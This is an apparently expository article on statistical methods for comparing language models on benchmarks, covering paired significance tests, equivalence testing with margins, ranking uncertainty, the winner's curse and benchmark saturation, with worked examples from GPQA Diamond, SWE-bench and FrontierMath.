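Developers usually publish only each model's total score, and totals don't show how often the models disagreed. The scores of 180 and 174 are compatible with very different results:

| Only A right | Only B right | p-value (exact McNemar test) | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.6 to 5.4 points |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 | −0.7 to 6.7 points |
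| 24 | 18 | 0.44 | −3.4 to 9.4 points |

In the first row, A solved every question that B solved and six more, so its lead is significant. In the last row, the models had no mistakes in common. A chart of the two totals with their separate error bars would look the same for all three rows.

Even so, the totals alone can sometimes settle whether a difference is significant. If each model took the test once and every answer is right or wrong, the evidence for the leader is strongest when it solved every question the other model solved. In that case, a lead of five questions gives a p-value of 0.06, and a lead of six gives 0.03. So a lead of fewer than six questions can never be significant at the 0.05 level in the exact test, however long the benchmark is. On a 30-problem AIME, six questions are 20 percentage points.

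This rule settles the comparison at the top of Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard in September 2026, where the leading model answered 189 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 185. If each score comes from a single run, the p-value is at least 0.125, no matter which questions the models missed.

At the other extreme, a lead can be large enough to be significant even if the models had no mistakes in common. If the lower-scoring model got 174 of 198 questions right, any lead of 13 questions (6.6 points) or more is that large. Leads of six to 12 questions may or may not be significant, and telling which requires question-level results.

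For longer tests or averages of several runs, a reader can still use the unpaired formula. For a single run of right-or-wrong questions, the standard errors can be calculated from the scores and the number of questions. If the models tend to miss the same questions, the unpaired formula overstates the uncertainty, so a significant result can be trusted but a nonsignificant one doesn't settle whether the models differ. Chandrahas used this approach to compare nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o was not significant, with a p-value of 0.065 after correction for the 36 possible pairs. A paired test might well have found it significant, but nobody outside the companies could run one without the question-level answers.

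*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a less cautious rule of thumb, which uses the standard error of one score as the standard error of the difference. It is a better guess for typical pairs of models, but it understates the uncertainty when two models disagree unusually often.

None of these methods corrects for different test settings. Chandrahas notes that the MMLU scores came from a single table that did not say whether one tester had produced them all. If one developer allowed its model more attempts or more time to think, a small p-value would show that the scores differ by more than chance would explain, but not that one model is better.

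Question-level results are sometimes public. Epoch AI publishes the models' answers and grades for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, including GPQA Diamond, where it has usually run each model 16 times. A reader can average each model's 16 results on every question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error of the 198 differences. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI shows the answers to only ten public questions. Developers who want to keep their questions secret could publish the correlation between two models' scores along with the standard errors, as Miller recommends. Readers could then calculate the paired standard error.

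## Showing that two models are equal

When a paired comparison finds no significant difference, the models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. With only five questions, one model could get everything right and the other everything wrong, and the exact McNemar test would still give a p-value of 0.06. In *Equivalence Tests* (2017), a guide for psychologists, Lakens describes how researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for proof that there is no effect.

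### The smallest difference a test can find

A nonsignificant result is better evidence if the test would probably have found any difference worth caring about. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Statisticians call that probability the test's power. Miller gives this formula for 80% power:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*ω*² + *σ*²(A)/*K* + *σ*²(B)/*K*) / *n*)

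The square root is the standard error of the paired difference. The test has *n* questions, and each model answers each question *K* times. *ω*² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' chances of success, and each *σ*² is the variance of a single answer from one model. An observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all results would fall short by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of results would be significant.

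Miller applies the formula to a test that has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions even with no randomness in the answers, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

These figures are somewhat too high because the calculation uses 1/9 for *ω*², but Miller's assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models makes it 1/12. With 1/12, the three results are 12.9 points, 6.8 points and about 730 questions.

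A bigger problem in applying them to frontier models is that Miller's two models solve only half the questions and disagree on more than 40%. Two strong models can't disagree that often, because at least one must be wrong each time they do. At the top of Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard, the leading model missed nine questions and Claude Fable 5.1 missed 13, so they disagreed on at least four questions (2%) and at most 22 (11%).

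*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two equally good models each answer a set of right-or-wrong questions once, the variance of the difference between their scores is *d*/*n*, where *d* is the share of questions on which they disagree and *n* is the number of questions. The minimum detectable difference is then about 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*). With 8% disagreement on 198 questions, it is 5.6 points, less than half of Miller's figure. But that is still a gap of 11 questions, and the models would disagree on only about 16, so the better model would have to answer 13 or 14 of those correctly. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 700 questions, and a 1-point difference about 6,300.

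### Testing for equality

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, short of testing every question in the pool. A tester can show only that the difference is smaller than some chosen amount. An equivalence test does this by starting from the assumption that the models differ and looking for evidence against it:

1. Fix the equivalence margin, the largest difference that one is willing to treat as no difference, before looking at the data.
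2. Test the hypothesis that model A is better by at least the margin. Reject it if A's observed lead is more than 1.645 standard errors below the margin, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value below 0.05.
3. Test the hypothesis that model B is better by at least the margin in the same way.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin only if both tests reject.

This procedure is usually called "two one-sided tests", or TOST. It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on its own side.

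Models A and B from the earlier worked case scored 180 and 174 out of 198, a difference of 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.88. The 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. This result is inconclusive. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends past 5 points, so we can't conclude that the models are equivalent within a 5-point margin.

The table shows four invented results for models that disagree on about 8% of questions, with a margin of 2 points.

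| Questions | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 9 | 7 | 1.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | no | not shown |
| 2,000 | 83 | 77 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 112 | 48 | 3.2 | 2.2 to 4.2 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 440 | 360 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | yes | yes |

In the last row, A is almost certainly better than B, but the difference is smaller than the margin chosen as meaningful. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, for example, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the margin of 10. *NOLLI* calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

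### How many questions an equivalence test needs

If two models are truly equal and disagree on a share *d* of questions, the number of questions that gives them an 80% chance of passing a test with margin *m* is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *d* / *m*²

The 1.28 is higher than the 0.84 in Miller's formula because equal models can fail the test on either side. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, each side may contribute only 10%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. If the models disagree on 8% of questions, a 5-point margin takes about 275 questions and a 2-point margin about 1,700.

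These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If A were one point better, a 2-point margin would take about 4,900 questions, because the true difference would be only one point from the edge of the margin. The figures also assume independent questions, right-or-wrong scoring, one answer per question from each model, and a good estimate of the disagreement rate. Benchmarks with groups of related questions need more questions in total. The formula relies on a bell curve, which is a rough approximation at 275 questions because the models would disagree on only 22 of them.

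GPQA Diamond is too short for most equivalence tests. If two models disagree on 8% of questions, the 90% interval for the difference in their scores is ±3.3 points, so even identical scores would not show equivalence within 3 points. Two truly equal models would pass a test with a 5-point margin only about 60% of the time. On a 30-problem AIME, the same disagreement rate would give an interval of about ±8.5 points.

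*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of the test lengths needed to compare a model with a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The tables use 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28, so equal models would pass only 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Correcting this raises every figure by about 39%. For GPQA questions and a 2-point margin, the typical requirement rises from 749 questions to about 1,040. This assumes a typical disagreement rate of 4.8% between a model and its copy, and models from different companies may well disagree more.

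Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones. The difference between the scores was zero, but its 90% interval extended almost 7 points to either side.

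### Choosing the margin

A small change in the margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared variants of a language model by their prediction error. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing such results can usually get the answer they want.

Researchers who haven't fixed a margin can still report which differences the data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, gives the smallest margin at which its test would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. For models A and B above, the bound is 6.1 points.

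One way to set a margin in advance is to decide how large a difference would matter in practice. Researchers studying lower back pain use a difference of 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A company that gives a model a million tasks a month could work out what 10,000 extra failures would cost. If that is the highest cost it would accept, its margin is one percentage point.

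For claims about convergence, it is more natural to base the margin on the usual gain from one model generation to the next. If a new generation typically adds 4 points on a test, then with a 2-point margin, models count as equal when they are less than half a generation apart. On the ECI, the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so a 3.5-point margin equals about three months of progress.

Near the top of the scale, the margin should depend on error rates. A model that scores 98% makes half as many errors as one that scores 96%, while a model that scores 60% makes only about 5% fewer errors than one that scores 58%. A 3-point margin would treat both pairs as equal. But a margin based on errors takes many questions to test. If a tester will accept at most 25% more errors than a 98% model makes, the margin is half a point, and testing it takes about 6,900 questions even if the two models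 disagree on only 2% of them.

A margin in points is also easier to meet when a test has many easy questions. Kübler and colleagues show that removing questions on which two models agree leaves the evidence for a difference unchanged, because the difference and its standard error grow in proportion. Adding easy questions shrinks both. Suppose A beats B on 13 of the 16 questions on which they disagree, a lead of 5 points on a 198-question test. Adding 802 questions that both models always solve reduces the lead to 1 point, with a 90% interval of about 0.3 to 1.7. The same two models would now pass as equivalent within 2 points.

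Some published margins are based on measurement noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than human raters typically disagree by. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7, for readers who prefer a looser standard.

### Eight models within five points

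*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, July 2026) applied an equivalence test to well-known models. In the study, 47 volunteers put 62 questions to ten AI products through the products' websites. They then rated each answer, without knowing which model had produced it, from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched a reference answer written by experts. The researchers converted each rating to a "deviation", (5 − rating)/4, so 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the worst possible result.

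Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%. The other eight products, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, were between 77.6% and 80.5%. Aledhari and colleagues report that all 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 of them within 3.

The study did not measure whether the answers were correct. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating if it took a different approach from the reference. Only 20 of the 62 questions were about reasoning or mathematics. Two of the eight products, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, ran on the same model. OpenAI's model was in the group of eight, but Anthropic's and Google's were far outside it, so the study provides no evidence that the three leading developers had converged.

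The eight products were easier to declare equivalent partly because their ratings were uniformly poor, which left them little room to differ. A deviation of 80% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8, close to the lowest possible. Scores near the end of a scale vary less from question to question, which narrows the interval for the difference. Across questions, the deviation had a standard deviation of 8 points for Llama, 18 for Claude and 26 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini were 2.4 points apart, but the 90% interval for their difference runs from roughly −4 to 9 points, so they would have failed the test that all 28 pairs of the eight passed.

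Models that were equivalent within 5 points could still differ detectably. Aledhari and colleagues call the eight models "statistically indistinguishable" because tests that ignored the pairing of questions found no significant differences among them. But ChatGPT's answers deviated more from the references than Llama's on 55 of the 62 questions. The average gap was 2.8 points, with a paired 90% interval of about 2.0 to 3.6, so Llama had a small but clear advantage. This pair would narrowly fail the unpaired equivalence test that the paper describes, with a p-value of about 0.06, but it easily passes a paired test.

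The choice of margin and models also made equivalence easier to show. The researchers say they set the 5-point margin in advance, but they justify it by the 30-to-48-point gap between the two groups of models, which they could have known only from the results. They also grouped the eight models for the test after seeing that their scores were close.

### "Indistinguishable" without an equivalence test

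Even so, Aledhari and colleagues tested for equivalence, which many papers that report ties do not do. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small models on recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant. It calls the differences among the best models on one dataset "statistically indistinguishable". The confidence intervals of the top five overlapped, and the p-values for the ten pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.34.

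That dataset had 500 requests. If two of the models disagreed on 20% of them, the minimum detectable difference was 5.6 points, so a 4-point lead could easily have gone unnoticed. Ganesh and colleagues also write, more cautiously, that this benchmark alone cannot reliably distinguish the leading models, which leaves open whether the models are equally good.

Claims that two models are equal often don't define "equal". Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly so. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and several are probably right.

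When Singh applied a 2-point margin to 309 comparisons of more recent compressed models, 53 showed equivalence, 19 showed a significant difference, and 240 were inconclusive on both tests. Since so many comparisons between a model and its own compressed copy are inconclusive, many comparisons between rival models on benchmarks of similar length probably are too.

### The probability that two models are equal

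Bayesian methods can give the probability that the difference between two models lies inside the margin. They start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible difference seemed before the test, and use the results to update it. If the updated distribution is a bell curve with average *D* and standard deviation *s*, then

P(difference within ±*m*) = Φ((*m* − *D*)/*s*) − Φ((−*m* − *D*)/*s*)

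where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The table applies this to models A and B. The flat prior treats all differences as equally likely. The other two priors are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 points. One is centered on zero, which might suit rival models of the same generation. The other is centered on a 4-point lead for A, which might suit a comparison where B is an older model.

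| Prior for A's lead | Probability of a difference within 2 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 29% | 85% |
| Centered on 0 | 61% | 99% |
| Centered on 4 | 14% | 87% |

The same test results make equality within 2 points either likely or unlikely, depending on the prior. The prior centered on zero put the probability at 68% before the test, so the results lowered it to 61%. Readers would miss this drop if a report gave only the final figure. The prior matters much less when the test is long.

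A prior that looks neutral can favor equality. Hariri and colleagues assume by default that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely on each question. With one run per model, a right answer then gives an estimated success rate of 2/3 and a wrong answer gives 1/3, which shrinks A's 3-point lead to 1 point. With ten runs, the lead would shrink only to 2.5 points. The method is meant for ranking models, and their ranking stays the same, but the smaller gap would make a claim of equality look stronger.

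One model can have a high probability of being better than another even when the two are probably nearly equal. For example, Epoch AI gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but the estimated gap is only about three ECI points. If the distribution of the gap is a bell curve centered on three points, its standard deviation is about 1.3 points. The probability that the two models are within 3.5 points of each other, equivalent to three months of progress, is then about 65%, while the probability that they are within 2 points is only about 22%.

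## Ranking many models at once

A leaderboard ranks its models even when they are all equally good. Suppose ten models each have a true average of 90% on questions like those in GPQA Diamond. On 198 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best and worst scores will differ by about 6.5 points on average.

Ranking is less noisy when all ten models answer the same questions, because an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change their order. If each score has a standard error of *s* and every pair of models has a correlation of *r*, the unshared part of the error has a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.5, this standard deviation is 1.5 points instead of 2.1, and the average gap between best and worst falls to 4.6 points.

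The gap also grows with the number of models, because a longer list has more chances of an extreme score:

| Number of equal models | Average gap, independent errors | Average gap, correlation 0.5 | Average excess of the top score, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

### Why the top score tends to be too high

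The last column shows what statisticians call the winner's curse. The top score on a list tends to exceed the model's true average, because coming first usually takes luck as well as ability. The lowest score tends to be too low for the same reason. The bias is largest when the models are close together, since a model far better than its rivals would come first without luck.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 programming tasks. Their snapshot of the leaderboard had 173 entries, most of which combined a model with particular surrounding software. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and they estimated the bias at 0.9 points. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

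To estimate the bias, they repeatedly drew a random set of 268 tasks, ranked the entries on it, and compared the winner's score on that set with its score on the full test. With sets of 500 tasks, the method would treat the gaps between nearly equal entries as real, even though they are partly luck. Smaller sets add enough noise to change the order of these entries, and they then scaled the result to the full test length.

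To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks, then scored the top model on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after. The largest correction on a full benchmark, 3.9 points, was for a test with 50 tasks.

These estimates leave out selective reporting, which adds to the bias. Suppose ten equal models have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and have no other error. With one run each, the top score is on average 3.1 points too high. If every developer runs its model four times and publishes the best result, the top score is the best of 40 runs and is on average 4.3 points too high. Publishing the average of the four runs would reduce the excess to 1.5 points. Picking the best of several effort levels, as OpenAI did in its table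 for Astra, has the same effect as picking the best run.

### Forty-five comparisons

Ten models make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). If all ten are equal and a tester compares every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs (45 × 0.05 = 2.25) will show a false difference on average. These false differences tend to cluster, because a model that scores high by luck can seem to beat several others. The chance of at least one false difference is still about 63%.

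The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, each needs a p-value below 0.0011, so a difference must exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of reporting one or more false differences to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false differences among those reported.

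Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine older models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of 100 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, which was not significant (paired 95% interval −1.4 to 9.7, Holm-corrected p = 0.20). Opus 5.5's leads over all the other models, including a 20.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, were significant (corrected p < 0.001).

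Correcting for many comparisons also makes real differences harder to find. Forty models make 780 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction a difference must exceed about 4 standard errors to be significant. Adding 30 weak models to a list of ten can therefore make a significant lead at the top nonsignificant, even though the leaders' scores haven't changed. A tester who cares about only one pair should name it in advance and test it without the correction.

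Checking a leaderboard repeatedly while results come in creates more chances for error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times during the test. Methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations. Khosravi and Huo propose a method that stays valid however often someone checks the ranking and whenever the test stops.

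### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a rank gives the positions that a model could plausibly hold. The economists Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a general method for ranking places by social mobility and countries by school results. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the steps, which for one language model are:

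1. Calculate the difference between its score and every other model's, with the standard error of each difference. If the models answered the same questions, the standard errors should reflect the correlation.
2. Simulate many sets of random errors with the same variances and correlations. Find the number of standard errors that the largest error in a set stays below 95% of the time.
3. Extend the interval for each difference by that many standard errors to either side.
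4. Count the models that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse. The best possible rank is one plus the first number. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the second.

If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 7. An interval for one model's rank accounts for nine comparisons, while intervals meant to be right for all ten models at once account for all 45. The table shows how large a difference must be to count as clear if the standard error of each difference is 2.1 points.

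| Purpose | Standard errors required | Difference required |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair named in advance | 1.96 | 4.1 points |
| Find one model's rank among ten | 2.69 | 5.6 points |
| Find all ten ranks at once | 3.16 | 6.6 points |
| Compare all 45 pairs with Bonferroni | 3.26 | 6.8 points |

*MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions, also calculates a range of possible ranks for each model by counting its significant paired differences from the others. If ten models each have a range of 1 to 10, the test may have been too short to separate them.

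Some leaderboards instead redraw the questions at random many times, rank the models each time, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This can make the ranking look too certain because it treats the observed gaps between equal models as real. In simulations where some models were tied, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from Holm-corrected tests. For tied models, an interval had to include every position they shared.

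The size of the leading group also depends on the confidence level. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 SWE-bench entries in the top group using 80% rank intervals, but 29 using 99% intervals.

### Estimating the true spread

A tester can also ask how much the models differ overall. Errors make scores more spread out than the models' true averages, so the estimate of the true variance is

true variance ≈ observed variance − average error variance × (1 − *r*)

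The factor (1 − *r*) is there because errors that the models share do not spread them out.

Suppose four models score 93%, 92%, 91% and 90% on a 198-question test. Their average is 91.5%. The squared distances from that average are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and dividing their sum by three gives an observed variance of 1.67. The error variances, from *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, are 3.3, 3.7, 4.1 and 4.5 squared points, or 3.92 on average. If the errors are independent, the estimated true variance is the observed variance minus the average error variance, or 1.67 − 3.92 = −2.25. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate becomes zero. The 3-point gap between the best and worst models is smaller than the gap of about 4 points that four equal models would typically show.

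When the estimated standard deviation is zero, the true one may still be larger. Each upper limit below is the largest true standard deviation that would produce scores this close together 5% of the time.

| Correlation between models | Error variance to subtract | Estimated true variance | Estimated true standard deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | −2.25 | 0 | 2.4 points |
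| 0.5 | 1.96 | −0.29 | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |

If the correlation is 0.5, the upper limit of 2.2 points would allow the true averages of four evenly spaced models to differ by about 5 points from best to worst. So the results are consistent both with no difference between the models and with a spread well above the 3 points observed.

If the correlation is 0.8, about half of the observed variance is real. Correcting for the winner's curse then reduces the best guess for the leader's true advantage over the group's average from 1.5 points to about 0.8. The same four scores on a test ten times as long would be much stronger evidence of a difference. On that longer test, at a correlation of 0.5, the estimated true standard deviation would be 1.2 points, almost as large as the observed 1.3.

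### Three rankings from 2026

Recent benchmarks have begun to publish the uncertainty in their rankings, but they differ in what they allow to vary.

In Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, 19 entrants each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the others' problems. The final rating gives equal weight to solving problems and to writing hard ones. Each model's possible ranks come from comparing its 95% interval with everyone else's:

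| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,919 | 1,856 to 2,000 | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,870 | 1,798 to 1,975 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,737 | 1,675 to 1,807 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,675 | 1,622 to 1,740 | 3 to 8 |

To get the intervals, the researchers resampled the problems 10,000 times, drawing 30 from each author each time. They kept the equal weights and did not have the models write or solve anything again. Gemini's first place depends on those weights, because GPT-5.4 led 2,268 to 2,214 on solving alone.

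Anthropic's position was also more certain than the range of 3 to 8 for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests. All five models that could trade places with Opus came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic itself, and one was GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. If each company is represented by its best model, the intervals put Anthropic third, clearly behind Google and OpenAI and clearly ahead of everyone else.

The size of a leading group can depend on the method used to compare models. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models, many of them older or small, on public administration tasks in the German benchmark *MÖVE*. In question answering, the top group consisted of the leader and the 15 models whose 95% intervals overlapped the leader's. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that many models have reached comparable performance and that users can choose among these 16 on other grounds. But a paired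 comparison might have separated some of them from the leader.

MÖVE computes its intervals by resampling the questions within each dataset, and it weights every dataset equally, however small. Weighting the datasets by size instead narrowed the intervals and shrank the top group from 16 models to four. Neither version accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows that this choice can matter a great deal, using 15 models and MMLU's 57 subjects. Treating every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation gave each model a single possible rank, but when the subjects were treated as the sample, the ranges of possible ranks overlapped and three models could have been fourth.

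MÖVE also kept the same judge, an AI model that graded some of the answers. In a separate check, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated gradings by one judge.

On the materials-science benchmark FrontierMat, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4%. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) resampled the 330 problems 10,000 times, and Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the resamples. They call the rankings stable, but their paired test found no significant difference between Astra and Sol.

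The two results are compatible because failing to come first in 3% of resamples corresponds to a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 97% is also not the probability that Astra is the best of the five, because every resample reused each model's single recorded answer to each problem. If Astra was lucky in its only run, that luck carried over into all 10,000 resamples.

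*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, instead keeps the questions fixed for its overall ranking and simulates new answers from a statistical model of each system's ability and each question's difficulty. The range of ranks it gives each model therefore shows how the order might change if the same models took the same tests again, but not if they were given new problems.

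## Tests that make models look more alike than they are

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum. Too few questions then remain for any ranking method to separate these models, and two can tie even if one is far more capable.

### Why scores bunch near the top

For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that shows what score to expect from a model of a given ability. The curves are logistic, which means that

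expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − difficulty)))

The difficulty is the ability at which a model gets half the questions right, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The table compares pairs of models five points apart in ability on an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a *k* of 0.2. The last column gives the number of questions a paired comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the two models' mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

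| Abilities | Expected scores | Gap in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and 135 | 1.8% and 4.7% | 2.9 points | about 570 |
| 140 and 145 | 11.9% and 26.9% | 15.0 | about 105 |
| 147.5 and 152.5 | 37.8% and 62.2% | 24.5 | about 60 |
| 155 and 160 | 73.1% and 88.1% | 15.0 | about 105 |
| 165 and 170 | 95.3% and 98.2% | 2.9 | about 570 |
| 175 and 180 | 99.3% and 99.8% | 0.4 | about 4,000 |

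The same difference in ability produces a gap of 24.5 points in the middle of the curve and less than half a point at the top. Near the top, the stronger model still makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the weaker one. But on a test of 198 questions, error rates of 4.7% and 1.8% are about nine and four mistakes, and luck can easily produce a difference of five.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve less steep. They separate models over a wider range of ability, but less sharply at any one level.

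Leading models now score so high on GPQA Diamond that a large difference in ability can barely change the score. In the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Astra scored 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, a difference of one or two questions. When Astra came out, it was nine points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.1 was also well ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the ECI, but it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, at 93.7%.

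In the same table, the five models with scores on both tests range from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 21.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. GPT-5.6 Sol was a point ahead of Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond and 30 points behind it on Terminal-Bench Science. The two tests require different skills, so saturation may explain only part of the contrast.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

If 4% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 96%. A model that solves 95% of the problems will score about 91.2%, and one that solves 99% will score about 95.0%. The gap in points hardly changes, but the weaker model will seem to make less than twice as many mistakes as the stronger one when it actually makes five times as many, because most of the stronger model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

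Wrong answer keys also make it hard to tell what the highest achievable score on a test is. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI took ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none. The June 2026 review of FrontierMath later found errors in 42% of the problems, so some of those ten may have been impossible to get right.

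Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems before the review. Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed seven. If correct solutions to all 19 would have been marked wrong, the highest score a model could realistically get on the old version was about 62%. Models could then have clustered at 60%, close to that limit, while the test appeared far from saturated.

### Equal on an exam, far apart on research problems

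Chen and colleagues also used FrontierMat, the materials-science benchmark they created, to compare the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a further-trained version of it. The original was the model as its Chinese developer released it, and the further training was mostly on materials-science literature.

| Test | Original | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaScQA (graduate entrance exam) | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.1 points |
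| MSQA (questions generated from papers) | 65.2% | 73.8% | 8.6 |
| MatSciBench (university textbooks) | 58.4% | 72.4% | 14.0 |
| FrontierMat (recent research results) | 36.7% | 55.4% | 18.7 |

MaScQA has 650 problems, so the difference of 0.1 points is less than one problem. Anyone who saw only that test would conclude that the extra training had done nothing.

The S-shaped curve explains most of the contrast, but not all of it. Going from 36.7% to 55.4% roughly doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers. If ability at MaScQA had improved as much, and its curve were equally steep, the score would have risen from 94.8% to about 97.5%, a gain of 2.7 points, or 17 or 18 problems. The shortfall could come from errors in MaScQA's answer key, or from training that helped more with research problems than with exam questions.

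The gain on FrontierMat may also overstate the improvement in reasoning, because some of it may come from answering more cautiously. Most of the benchmark's 330 problems have several correct options, and a model gets no credit if it picks any wrong option. The trained model picked extra options on only 5% of those problems, while four of the five general-purpose models in the study did so on 35% to 49%. But the gains on MSQA and MatSciBench suggest that the trained model also improved at materials science.

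### How common saturation is

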